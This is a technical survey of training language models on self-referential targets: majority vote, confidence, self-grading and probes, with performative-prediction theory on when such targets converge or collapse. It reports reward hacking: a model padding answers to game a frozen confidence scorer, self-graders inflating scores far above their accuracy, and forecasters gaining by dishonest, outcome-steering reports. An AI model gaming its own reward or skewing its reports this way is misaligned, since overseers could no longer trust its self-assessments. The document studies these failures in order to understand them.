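# Training a model on its own beliefs, confidence or activations: when it yields honest self-report and when it collapses

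## What is a self-referential training target, and what can training on one lead to?

A self-referential training target is a label or reward that a training procedure computes from the model it is training, or from a copy of that model. It may be the answer a language model gives most often to a question, its confidence in its own output, the grade it gives its own essay, or a measurement from inside the network. Such a target changes as training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs), unlike the targets used in most machine learning. When a person labels a photograph as showing a cat, for example, the label stays fixed while training adjusts the parameters until the model's answer matches it.

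Developers use self-referential targets partly because they have nothing better. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, cite the cost of human-written answers and the difficulty of getting reliable ones once models match or surpass experts in a field. Training a model to report how sure it is that a treaty dates from 1648, or whether a hint in the question changed its answer, requires labels from that model, because no answer key contains them.

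### Fixed points in a model with one number

If θ is the model's parameters and F is one step of training, repeated training turns θ into F(θ), then F(F(θ)), and so on. A fixed point is a model that training doesn't change, so F(θ) = θ. It is stable if training brings the model back after a small disturbance, unstable if training moves it further away, and neutral if training does neither. A fixed point, even a very stable one, is degenerate when it satisfies the target without carrying the information anyone wanted, as when a model gives the same answer to every question and so always agrees with itself.

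Suppose a model only answers one yes-or-no question, and let p be its probability of "yes". Each training step moves p a tenth of the way towards a target T, so the new value is p + 0.1 × (T − p).

Suppose T is an outside frequency. The right answer was "yes" in 70% of recorded cases, so T = 0.7. A model that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.25, then to 0.295, and the remaining gap shrinks by a tenth at every step. A model that starts at 0.9 comes down in the same way. The value 0.7 is the only fixed point, and it is stable.

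Now let T be p itself. The correction T − p is then always zero, so every value of p is a fixed point and training on this target never changes p. These fixed points are neutral, meaning that if some other influence moves p from 0.2 to 0.3, training leaves it at 0.3.

When the target T is the majority answer, T is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. A model that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.64, then 0.676, and on towards 1, while one that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.36, then 0.324, and on towards 0. Both 0 and 1 are stable fixed points. If p is exactly one half and the rule sets T to one half for ties, the model stays there, but this fixed point is unstable because any small disturbance sends the model towards 0 or 1. The rule doesn't use the right answer, so if the truth is "yes", the model that started at 0.4 still ends up certain of "no".

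The same thing happens in language models, at least in theory. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, and He et al. prove a similar result, assuming that the majority answer never switches and that every step raises its share. The one-number model omits the fact that a real language model answers many questions with one set of parameters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse of such training to this fact.

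### The parts of a training scheme

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats, a process called sampling. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, and an experimenter can estimate p by drawing a hundred answers and counting.

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores each sampled output. A policy gradient method then raises the probability of outputs that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a model's own confidence as the reward, with no answer key. The model wrote seven solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers scored each solution by the model's confidence while writing it. They then subtracted the group's mean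 score and divided by the standard deviation. Training made solutions with a positive result more likely.

Confidence in this sense is closely related to entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outputs. For a yes-or-no answer, entropy in bits is 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.47 at p = 0.9, and 0 at certainty, so rewarding low entropy rewards a model for being confident.

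Most schemes also include a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. Training then maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π‖π₀), where π is the current model's distribution over outputs and π₀ is the reference model's. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over outputs drawn from π, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty; Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 by default.

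The target can be computed by the live model or by a frozen copy, saved earlier and unchanged by training. Using a frozen copy keeps the target from moving, but the model can still learn to exploit it. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy to score confidence, the model began appending an easy, already solved problem to its answer after about 100 updates, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the live model avoided this in the same experiment, but it is unlikely to prevent collapse in general. He and colleagues tuned five self-computed rewards, all read from the live model, and nearly every setting eventually degraded.

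Another choice, less visible but sometimes decisive, is whether gradients flow through the target. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the loss (the measure of error). When the target also depends on the parameters, the procedure can either treat it as a constant, which is called stop-gradient, or include its dependence on the parameters when computing the gradient. In the one-number model, suppose the loss is the cross-entropy −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), with the target q set equal to p. At any given p, the loss has the same value under both procedures, but its gradient can differ. If the procedure treats q as a constant, the gradient is zero and the model stays where it is, as in the neutral case above. If the procedure differentiates through q as well, the loss is the entropy of p, and reducing it drives p to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, unless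 p starts at exactly one half.

Full-size image models show the same effect. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), a network learned by making its outputs for two altered versions of a picture agree. With stop-gradient, accuracy improved steadily. Without it, the network soon produced the same output for every picture, which minimized the loss but left accuracy at chance, 0.1%. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that for linear networks this collapse always happens unless the procedure uses stop-gradient or takes its target from a moving average of past parameters. Policy gradient methods treat the reward as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. That may explain why Zhao and colleagues could train reliably with their confidence measure as a reward, but saw performance collapse when they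 used it directly as a loss. However, the target can still change under stop-gradient, and the majority-vote model above goes to 0 or 1 even with no gradient through its target.

Some targets come from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from those numbers. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes predicted whether a model's answer would be correct before the model gave it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a model for correcting false claims. They ran the probes on the activations of the frozen original model, not those of the model in training. A separate model that could search the web to check facts had supplied the labels for their false-claim probe, so the reward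 relied partly on outside information.

### Honest, degenerate and manipulated outcomes

A self-report is honest here if it matches the model's actual state and continues to match when that state changes. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this directly by training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were absent. The labels described how the model had behaved before this training, and a KL penalty kept its behaviour close to that starting point. Its behaviour still drifted a little, so some labels went out of date. On test questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time, compared with 82% on a similar task about moral judgements and 63% on one about refusing requests. Without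 the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

The image network reached the degenerate outcome when it gave the same output for every picture. Language models reach it in messier ways. He and colleagues rewarded a small model for low average entropy per token, and it padded its responses with repeated text, which is easy to predict. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the answers got shorter, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one.

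In a manipulated state, the model meets the target by changing what the procedure measures or the reading it produces. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B summarize news articles in one sentence each and grade its own summaries from 0 to 1. When the grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from the reference summary, accuracy was about 0.20. A third group of models also graded their own summaries, but the grades didn't affect the reward. Their grades still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the models that set their own reward, so a large part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence rather than a response to the incentive.

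Degenerate and manipulated outcomes are not always clearly distinct. A model that always gives itself full marks is also producing a constant output, but this counts as manipulation because the model's own output served as the measurement.

### The model's state and the world

Whether a self-report matches the model's state is a separate question from whether that state matches the world, though people often confuse the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the agent itself thinks most probable. An agent can always be honest in this sense, even when it is badly informed and its answer is wrong.

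A model's stated confidence can be compared with its own state or with the world. Suppose a model answers the same question a hundred times and gives the year 1648 in sixty of them. If it then says "I am about 60% sure it was 1648", the report matches its state. Calibration is a match between confidence and how often the answers are actually right. For example, answers given with 60% confidence should be right 60% of the time. Calibration does not guarantee discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

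Researchers separately score how closely a model's expressed confidence matches its intrinsic confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) averages the gap between the two across the sentences of a response and subtracts the result from 1. A model that sounds 95% sure of a single claim on which its samples agree 60% of the time scores 0.65. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version that gives equal weight to every level of intrinsic confidence. These scores are poor, since a model that always sounded completely certain would score about 0.5.

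The two questions also call for different training data. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts its method, which aims to make a model state the uncertainty it already has, with training for calibration, which needs labels for which answers were correct. A self-referential target can supply the data for stating existing uncertainty, but it carries information about the world only to the extent that the model's state already does. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), low entropy is an informative reward only if the model already puts useful probability on good solutions and its confidence correlates with being right.

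Training can also make a model's report match its state by changing the state instead of the report. A model that says it is certain of its majority answer, but gives that answer with probability 0.6, is misreporting. If it is then trained on that answer until the probability reaches 1, the same report becomes accurate. A single matching report is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and it matters whether the report also changes when something else changes the state.

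### The families of schemes

He et al. distinguish rewards that come from the model's own probabilities and samples from rewards that come from outside, such as running a program against tests or checking a proof with software. Outside checks are not self-referential, even though they need no human labels. Self-referential schemes differ in what they use from the model.

| Family | What the procedure reads from the model | What training favours |
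|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | The most common answer among its samples | Giving that answer |
| Certainty reward | The probability or entropy of its output | Outputs it is surer of |
| Self-grading | Its verdict on its own work | Work, or verdicts, that earn a high grade |
| Consistency search | Activations on yes-or-no questions, without labels | A classifier whose verdicts fit together |
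| Stated confidence | Agreement among its repeated answers | Words or numbers that match that agreement |
| Self-description | Its behaviour with and without a cue | A correct account of the cue's effect |
| Admission of faults | Its own earlier answer or conduct | Owning up to errors and lies |
| Activation reward | A probe's reading of its activations | Outputs that the probe rates highly |

### History

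Self-referential training targets are older than language models. *CrisisMatch* (2023) traces self-training, in which a classifier labels new examples and then learns from its own labels, to Scudder in 1965 and McLachlan in 1975. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, added a term to the usual training objective to reward confident predictions on unlabelled examples, and showed that self-training is a special case of this method. They also warned that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the idea to neural networks by treating the network's top class as the true label and recomputing it at every update. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%. The weakness of this approach is that the network fits its own mistakes and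 grows more confident in them, a problem called confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, reduced it by blending pairs of training examples and putting a minimum number of truly labelled ones in every batch. They also needed a penalty to stop the network from assigning everything to one class early in training. All three methods used some true labels, but many of the language-model methods descended from them use none.

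## When does a target that moves with the model settle down?

In the one-number model, the point where training settled depended on how the target T responded to p. The general theory of such responses comes from performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea back to Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting. In a self-referential scheme, the model takes the place of the applicant or the drivers, because training on the target changes the model that supplies it.

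### Stable and optimal reports

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model with parameters θ that, once in use, produces data with a distribution D(θ). A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. They define two kinds of solution:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
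- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when every candidate is judged on the data that the candidate would produce. This takes the model's own influence into account.

Calling a model "performatively stable" means only that it is a fixed point of retraining, and that fixed point may be unstable. Below, "stable fixed point" keeps its earlier meaning.

Suppose an institute publishes a probability r for some event, and publication makes the event's actual probability q = 0.2 + 0.5r. The only accurate report is r = 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the institute starts at 0.9 and always publishes the q that its last report produced, it publishes 0.65, then 0.525, then 0.4625. The distance to 0.4 halves each time because the slope of q with respect to r is 0.5.

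Suppose the institute is scored with the Brier score, −(y − r)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so if the report had no effect on the event, reporting the true probability would earn the best expected score. Here the report does affect the event, and the expected score is −(0.2 + 0.1r). That is highest at r = 0, so the institute does best by reporting that the event is impossible, even though it then happens 20% of the time.

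The reason is that the expected Brier loss is the sum of (r − q)², which measures how wrong the report is, and q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). With the honest report of 0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.24. A report of 0 raises the first term to 0.04 but lowers the second to 0.16, so the total falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

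### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model if ε < γ/β, given three assumptions about the constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of probability, times the distance moved, needed to turn one into the other.
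- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, both when the parameters change and when the data change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex, and it rises at least as steeply as a parabola on either side of its minimum.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. This bound is smaller when the loss is more curved (larger γ) and larger when the data shift more in response to the model (larger ε). In the institute's case, the squared error has β = γ = 2 and the sensitivity ε is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5, the same as the slope. The theorem guarantees that a report starting at 0.9 comes within 0.01 of the fixed point after eight rounds, though six are enough.

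Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one assumption is dropped. In one of their examples, the loss is βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the data depend on the model through y = εθ. The only fixed point is θ = 0. But the loss has no curvature in θ, so even a tiny positive y makes −1 the best choice, and a tiny negative y makes 1 the best. Retraining therefore jumps between −1 and 1 for ever, however small ε is. Retraining doesn't always oscillate when the condition fails, but, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

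Most training takes small steps instead of refitting the model completely, which can help the target settle. Suppose the response is q = 1 − r. The only fixed point is 0.5, but an institute that starts at 0.3 and refits completely alternates between 0.7 and 0.3. If it moves only a tenth of the way each time, it goes from 0.3 to 0.34, then 0.372, and on towards 0.5. For a single number and small enough steps, a fixed point is stable if the slope of the response there is below 1, even if it is steeply negative.

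This explains how the three targets behave in the one-number model. The slope is 0 when the target is an outside frequency and exactly 1 when it is the model's own probability. The majority answer jumps at one half, so no finite slope describes it.

### Existence, uniqueness and several fixed points

A fixed point may not be unique, and even a unique one may not be stable. Existence requires the weakest assumptions. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, reports that the economists Grunberg and Modigliani had already shown that a correct public forecast exists if outcomes depend continuously on predictions. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the theorem means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. If the curve's slope is below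 1 in absolute value everywhere, there is only one fixed point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

A curve that is steep in the middle can cross the diagonal three times. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability r of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing it, and the actual probability becomes

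q = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The forecast is correct at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope is above 1 at 0.6 (1.225) and below 1 at 0.1 (0.4) and 0.9 (0.64), so retraining moves the forecast away from 0.6 and towards one of the other two. A newspaper forecast that starts at 0.55 ends up at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 ends up at 0.9. Both final forecasts are honest, and only the starting point determined whether the bank would probably survive or probably fail.

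If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. For example, if the event happens whenever the forecast is one half or less, and never happens otherwise, retraining moves a forecast of 0 to 1 and then back to 0. The majority answer also jumps at one half, but upwards, which creates stable fixed points at 0 and 1.

With many parameters, a fixed point may exist but be very hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once εβ/γ even slightly exceeds 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and no efficient method is known for that. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the response is a straight-line function of the parameters. When the ratio is below 1, retraining works, but the number of rounds needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − εβ/γ) as the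 ratio approaches 1.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by seeking a mixture of models instead of a single one. They consider no-regret training methods, whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a learner saves every model it produces and then deploys one at random, no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the resulting data. The proof assumes nothing about how the data respond to the deployed model, so it covers jumps. For convex losses, the mixture's excess loss after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that the existence of such mixtures also follows directly from the minimax theorem of game theory, and studies how to reach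 them with fewer deployments.

But a stable mixture is much weaker than an honest report. In the example with the jump at one half, a learner that starts at 0 and refits to its whole history then forecasts 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half, while the event alternates between happening and not happening. The forecasts are right on average, but each later one gives about even odds on an event that the forecast itself has made certain or impossible.

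### What proper scoring rules can and can't do

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score reduces the error in the institute's best report but does not eliminate it. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, and its negative is the usual training loss for language models. Under this score, the institute would do best to report about 0.18, and the event would then have a probability of about 0.29.

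Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem in every case. For any such rule, and any fixed point other than complete certainty, there is a response with slope below 1 under which that fixed point is unique but some other report scores better. Their argument starts from a world in which every report comes true. The forecaster then picks the report with the best score, and proper scoring rules generally give higher scores to confident reports that come true than to uncertain ones. If the response is then changed very slightly, so that only one uncertain report comes true exactly, the confident report is still nearly accurate and still scores better.

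They also show that this is the normal case. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p, and let f(r) be the event's probability after a report r. At any best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1,

G″(r) × (r − f(r)) = f′(r) × G′(r).

If the report is honest, the left side is zero. The right side is then zero only if the report has no local influence on the event or if G is flat at that point, which for the Brier score happens only at a report of 0.5. For responses drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance of such a coincidence is zero.

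The error, measured as the distance between the best-scoring report and the truth, is at most the steepest slope of f times the steepest slope of G, divided by the least curvature of G. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, this limit is half the slope of f. The limit for the institute is therefore 0.25, and its actual error was 0.2. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point.

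For questions with two outcomes, an exponential scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, provided the slope of f has a known bound. However, the penalty for a given error then varies enormously between probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is true of every rule that makes the error arbitrarily small. A model trained this way might learn to be accurate near 2/3 but barely learn to be accurate near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

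When there are several fixed points, a learner that maximises its score would choose one with the highest expected score. A fixed point between two others never scores higher than both, because G is convex. In the bank example, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier score of −0.09, against −0.24 for 0.6. But the newspaper scores best by dishonestly announcing that a run is certain. The run then happens with probability 0.946, which gives an expected score of −0.054.

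### Matching the target and influencing it

The training method determines whether a learner behaves like the retraining institute or the score-maximising one, even if the score is the same. Suppose a training procedure observes an outcome y, holds it fixed and moves r in the direction that raises −(y − r)². The average gradient is 2(q − r), which is zero only when the report is true, so the institute ends at 0.4. This is the stop-gradient method from the one-number model, applied to the world's response.

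If the procedure uses a policy gradient with the score as the reward, the institute's report r drifts to 0. Low values of r get higher rewards on average, partly because they make the event rarer. The procedure doesn't need to differentiate through the world's response, because each reward already includes the effect of the report. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the same happens if a model learns the average score of each possible prediction and then picks the prediction with the highest average. It can also happen indirectly, when developers search over training settings and keep those with the best total score.

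They give several schemes that do lead to fixed points under suitable conditions:

- In repeated risk minimization, the procedure refits the prediction to the latest distribution of outcomes.
- Gradient training on sampled outcomes takes small steps in the same direction, with the outcomes held fixed.
- In their version of no-regret learning, the comparison is with an expert who knows the true probability after each report. Average regret goes to zero exactly when the average error does, assuming among other things that the response is continuous. The predictions may still move between several fixed points.
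- In a prediction market, many traders each contribute a small part of the published forecast. A trader's possible error shrinks in proportion to that share, because each has little influence to exploit.

These schemes have the advantage of giving the learner no incentive to favor one fixed point over another, but the starting point determines which one it reaches, as in the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues add that even a scheme with the right incentives on its training examples may produce a model that pursues a different goal in new situations.

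A learner that does optimise its influence will tend to favour states that are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster of traffic on two roads, one of them hard to predict. If it falsely forecasts a terrible jam on that road, everyone takes the more predictable one, where its forecasts are good, and nobody finds out that the jam forecast was false. They also give a numerical example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm, in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of −0.25. A forecaster can improve this to about −0.19 by falsely giving the better option a 20% chance, which diverts the decision-maker to the worse one.

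One remedy is to score a forecast only on its accuracy, not on how predictable the event is. Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of the event's own unpredictability, which leaves only the error (r − q)². The institute's loss is then 0.04 for reporting 0 and zero for reporting 0.4, so the honest report scores best. Estimating the error without bias requires at least two outcomes under the same report. Getting two is often impossible for elections or bank runs, but it's easy when the event is a model's answer to a question, because the model can answer again. This remedy favors no fixed point over another, because every correct forecast has zero error.

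Another remedy is to forecast what would happen under each possible reaction to the forecast. A public forecast of many infections may prompt distancing rules that prevent them, so there may be no single forecast that would turn out correct. Forecasts of infections with and without the rules can both be correct, if the forecast affects infections only through the rules. But Boeken and colleagues prove that forecasting this way doesn't by itself give forecasters an incentive to be honest under ordinary scoring rules, as the case of the two options shows.

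### When the model predicts itself

Much of this theory applies directly if D(θ) is the distribution of labels that a training scheme computes from the model. The theory requires that the same parameters always produce the same distribution, which holds when the live model supplies the labels under a fixed procedure. If a frozen copy supplies them, the distribution does not depend on θ, so the sensitivity is zero. A target computed from a moving average of past parameters depends on the model's history, so it requires an extended version of the theory.

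The assumption of weak influence often fails. A bank's forecast is one of many causes of default, but the model alone determines its majority answer. When a scheme trains an output towards itself, the slope is 1 or more, at least in places, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. But with stated confidence and descriptions of behaviour, the report and the thing reported are separate outputs of the same network, so training the report affects the target only if it also changes the behaviour. If that effect is small, the slope may be well below 1.

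Strong convexity also fails. Farina and Perdomo point out that squared error and logarithmic loss lack it even for simple linear models, unless the developer adds a penalty on the parameters. The loss of a large neural network isn't even convex. The theorem can therefore explain why a scheme is stable or unstable when we treat the scheme as a change in probabilities, but it can't guarantee that a training run will be stable.

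A penalty for moving away from a reference model helps convergence by increasing the curvature of the loss, but it also moves the fixed point. Suppose the institute minimises its squared error plus the squared distance from a reference report of 0.8. The slope of retraining falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the institute now settles on a report of 0.67, although the event's probability is 0.53. If the target is simply the model's own report, the same penalty replaces the line of neutral fixed points with a single stable one at 0.8, so training reliably converges to the reference model's report. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that enough regularization to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful solutions.

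The incentive to make things predictable can be stronger for a model, which may be able to make its own behaviour completely predictable, while the institute could lower the event's probability only to 0.2. If a model earns a Brier score for stating how often it will give a certain answer, it can get the maximum by always giving that answer and saying so. The report is then accurate, but the reward has changed the behaviour being measured. With the unpredictability subtracted, this report still gets full marks, but so does any other accurate report.

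The strength of this incentive depends on how much a single output can affect its own reward. In a majority vote among many samples, one answer rarely changes the result, so a policy gradient mostly reinforces agreement with the existing majority. Collapse can still follow because the majority grows from one update to the next. When the reward is the model's grade for its own work, the sampled output sets the reward directly, so inflated grades earn more reward from the first update.

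## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

The majority-vote reward turns a model's most common answer into the label for its own training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used it to train language models on test questions without their answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed nearly the same method at the same time. In Zuo and colleagues' version, each question goes through four steps:

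1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and takes the most common one as the label.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. A policy gradient update, using 32 of the solutions, raises the probability of those that scored above average.

The updated model then writes new solutions, and the next vote may have a different result.

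Suppose eight solutions give the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, so five solutions get a reward of 1 and three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625, and the update makes 12 more likely and 15 and 9 less likely. The most common answer doesn't have to be a majority. On a hard problem with scattered answers, a tenth of the solutions may be enough to set the label.

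### The update for a single problem

He and colleagues work out how far one update can move the model on a problem treated in isolation. They include a KL penalty of weight β, and their reference model is the model just before the update. If the reward r is held fixed, the best new distribution has an exact formula: multiply the old probability of each solution by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solutions that reach the majority answer therefore gain a factor of e^(1/β), and the rest gain nothing. If p is the majority answer's share, its new share is

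p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, a full step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β).

With β = 1 this factor is about 2.72. If the majority answer starts with a share of 0.6, its odds are 1.5. One full step raises the odds to 4.08, a share of 0.80, and a second raises them to 11.1, a share of 0.92. Accuracy on this problem therefore rises from 60% to 92% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 40% to 8% if it is wrong and the only other answer is right.

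The result depends on which reference model the KL penalty uses. If it always used the original model, the odds could never exceed e^(1/β) times the original odds, and the share in this example would stop at 0.80. But developers use much weaker penalties. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the factor e^1000, so the share could still practically reach 1. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs.

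A real update goes only part of the way. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* gives the average movement when there are two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and three samples. A sampled "yes" earns the reward if at least one of the other two samples is also "yes", which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². A sampled "no" earns it with probability 1 − p². The difference between them is 2p − 1. The policy gradient multiplies this by p(1 − p), so the average change in the logarithm of the odds is proportional to

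p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This drift is zero at p = 0, ½ and 1, which are also the fixed points of the one-number model. It is negative between 0 and ½ and positive between ½ and 1. Larger groups of samples and the usual variants of the policy gradient give the same fixed points.

The speed, however, is different from the one-number model, where the gap to 1 shrank by a tenth at every step. Here the drift is 0.048 at p = 0.6, peaks at 0.096 near p = 0.79, and is below 0.01 at p = 0.99. When a method subtracts the group's mean reward, a group of identical answers produces no update, and near p = 1 most groups contain only identical answers.

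### Does the majority answer always take over?

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. Under these conditions, the share's distance from 1 eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per full step. In the limit, the solutions that lead to the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities.

A share can keep rising without converging to 1. It could go from 0.6 to 0.65, 0.675 and 0.6875, gaining half as much each time, and never pass 0.7. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full-step share. One inequality in the proof is reversed. It implies that the gap to 1 shrinks at its final rate from the beginning, but the gap shrinks more slowly at first. In the example with β = 1, full steps multiply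 the gap by 0.49, then 0.42, then 0.39, approaching 0.37. The proof is easy to repair because the first factor is the largest and is below 1.

Small policy gradient steps may not meet the stronger condition. When the gap d = 1 − p is small, a full step removes a fixed fraction of d, but the three-sample drift removes an amount proportional to d². For an isolated problem, the share still approaches 1, as in the theorem, but the gap after t updates is roughly proportional to 1/t, so it shrinks much more slowly than at the theorem's rate.

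The other condition, a majority that never changes, depends on the number of samples. If the model gives one of two answers with probability p = 0.6, a vote of three samples picks the other answer 35% of the time, and a vote of 65 samples does so about 5% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling error from the error that remains when the model's true majority answer is wrong. With two possible answers and m samples, the chance that the vote misses the true majority is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), so more samples soon make the sampling error negligible, but they don't correct a true majority that is wrong.

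He and colleagues checked both conditions on four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per update. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples. None lost its lead in 50 updates, and their shares ended between 98.5% and 99.8%. This supports the theorem, but in a very favourable setting. The default runs used eight samples per problem, so an answer with a 10% share would often lose the vote.

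He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 random MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. They rewarded certainty (the average log-probability of a solution's tokens) instead of using a vote. Training corrected the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token, on two problems and made it wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became surer of what it already preferred. Even the two corrections followed an existing preference, because the solution with the highest reward was usually right although the greedy answer was wrong.

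### Gains beyond the original majority vote

If training on one problem did not affect the model's answers to others, it could raise the accuracy of single answers only to that of the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found larger gains. They trained models separately on each of four tests: the mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and AMC, MATH-500, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were right.

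| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

He and colleagues compare the Qwen model's trained score of 68.1% with a majority vote of 1,024 answers from the untrained model, which scored 50.8%. They label the test AIME 2024, but the trained scores match the ones Zuo and colleagues report for AMC. Zuo and colleagues also trained this model on MATH-500 with the true answers, and training on the majority vote did almost as well.

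Part of their explanation is what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong label still produces the right reward. If the right answer is 7 and the vote wrongly picks 3, a solution that answers 5 still correctly gets a reward of 0. When training on AIME began, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were scattered and few of them matched the wrong label.

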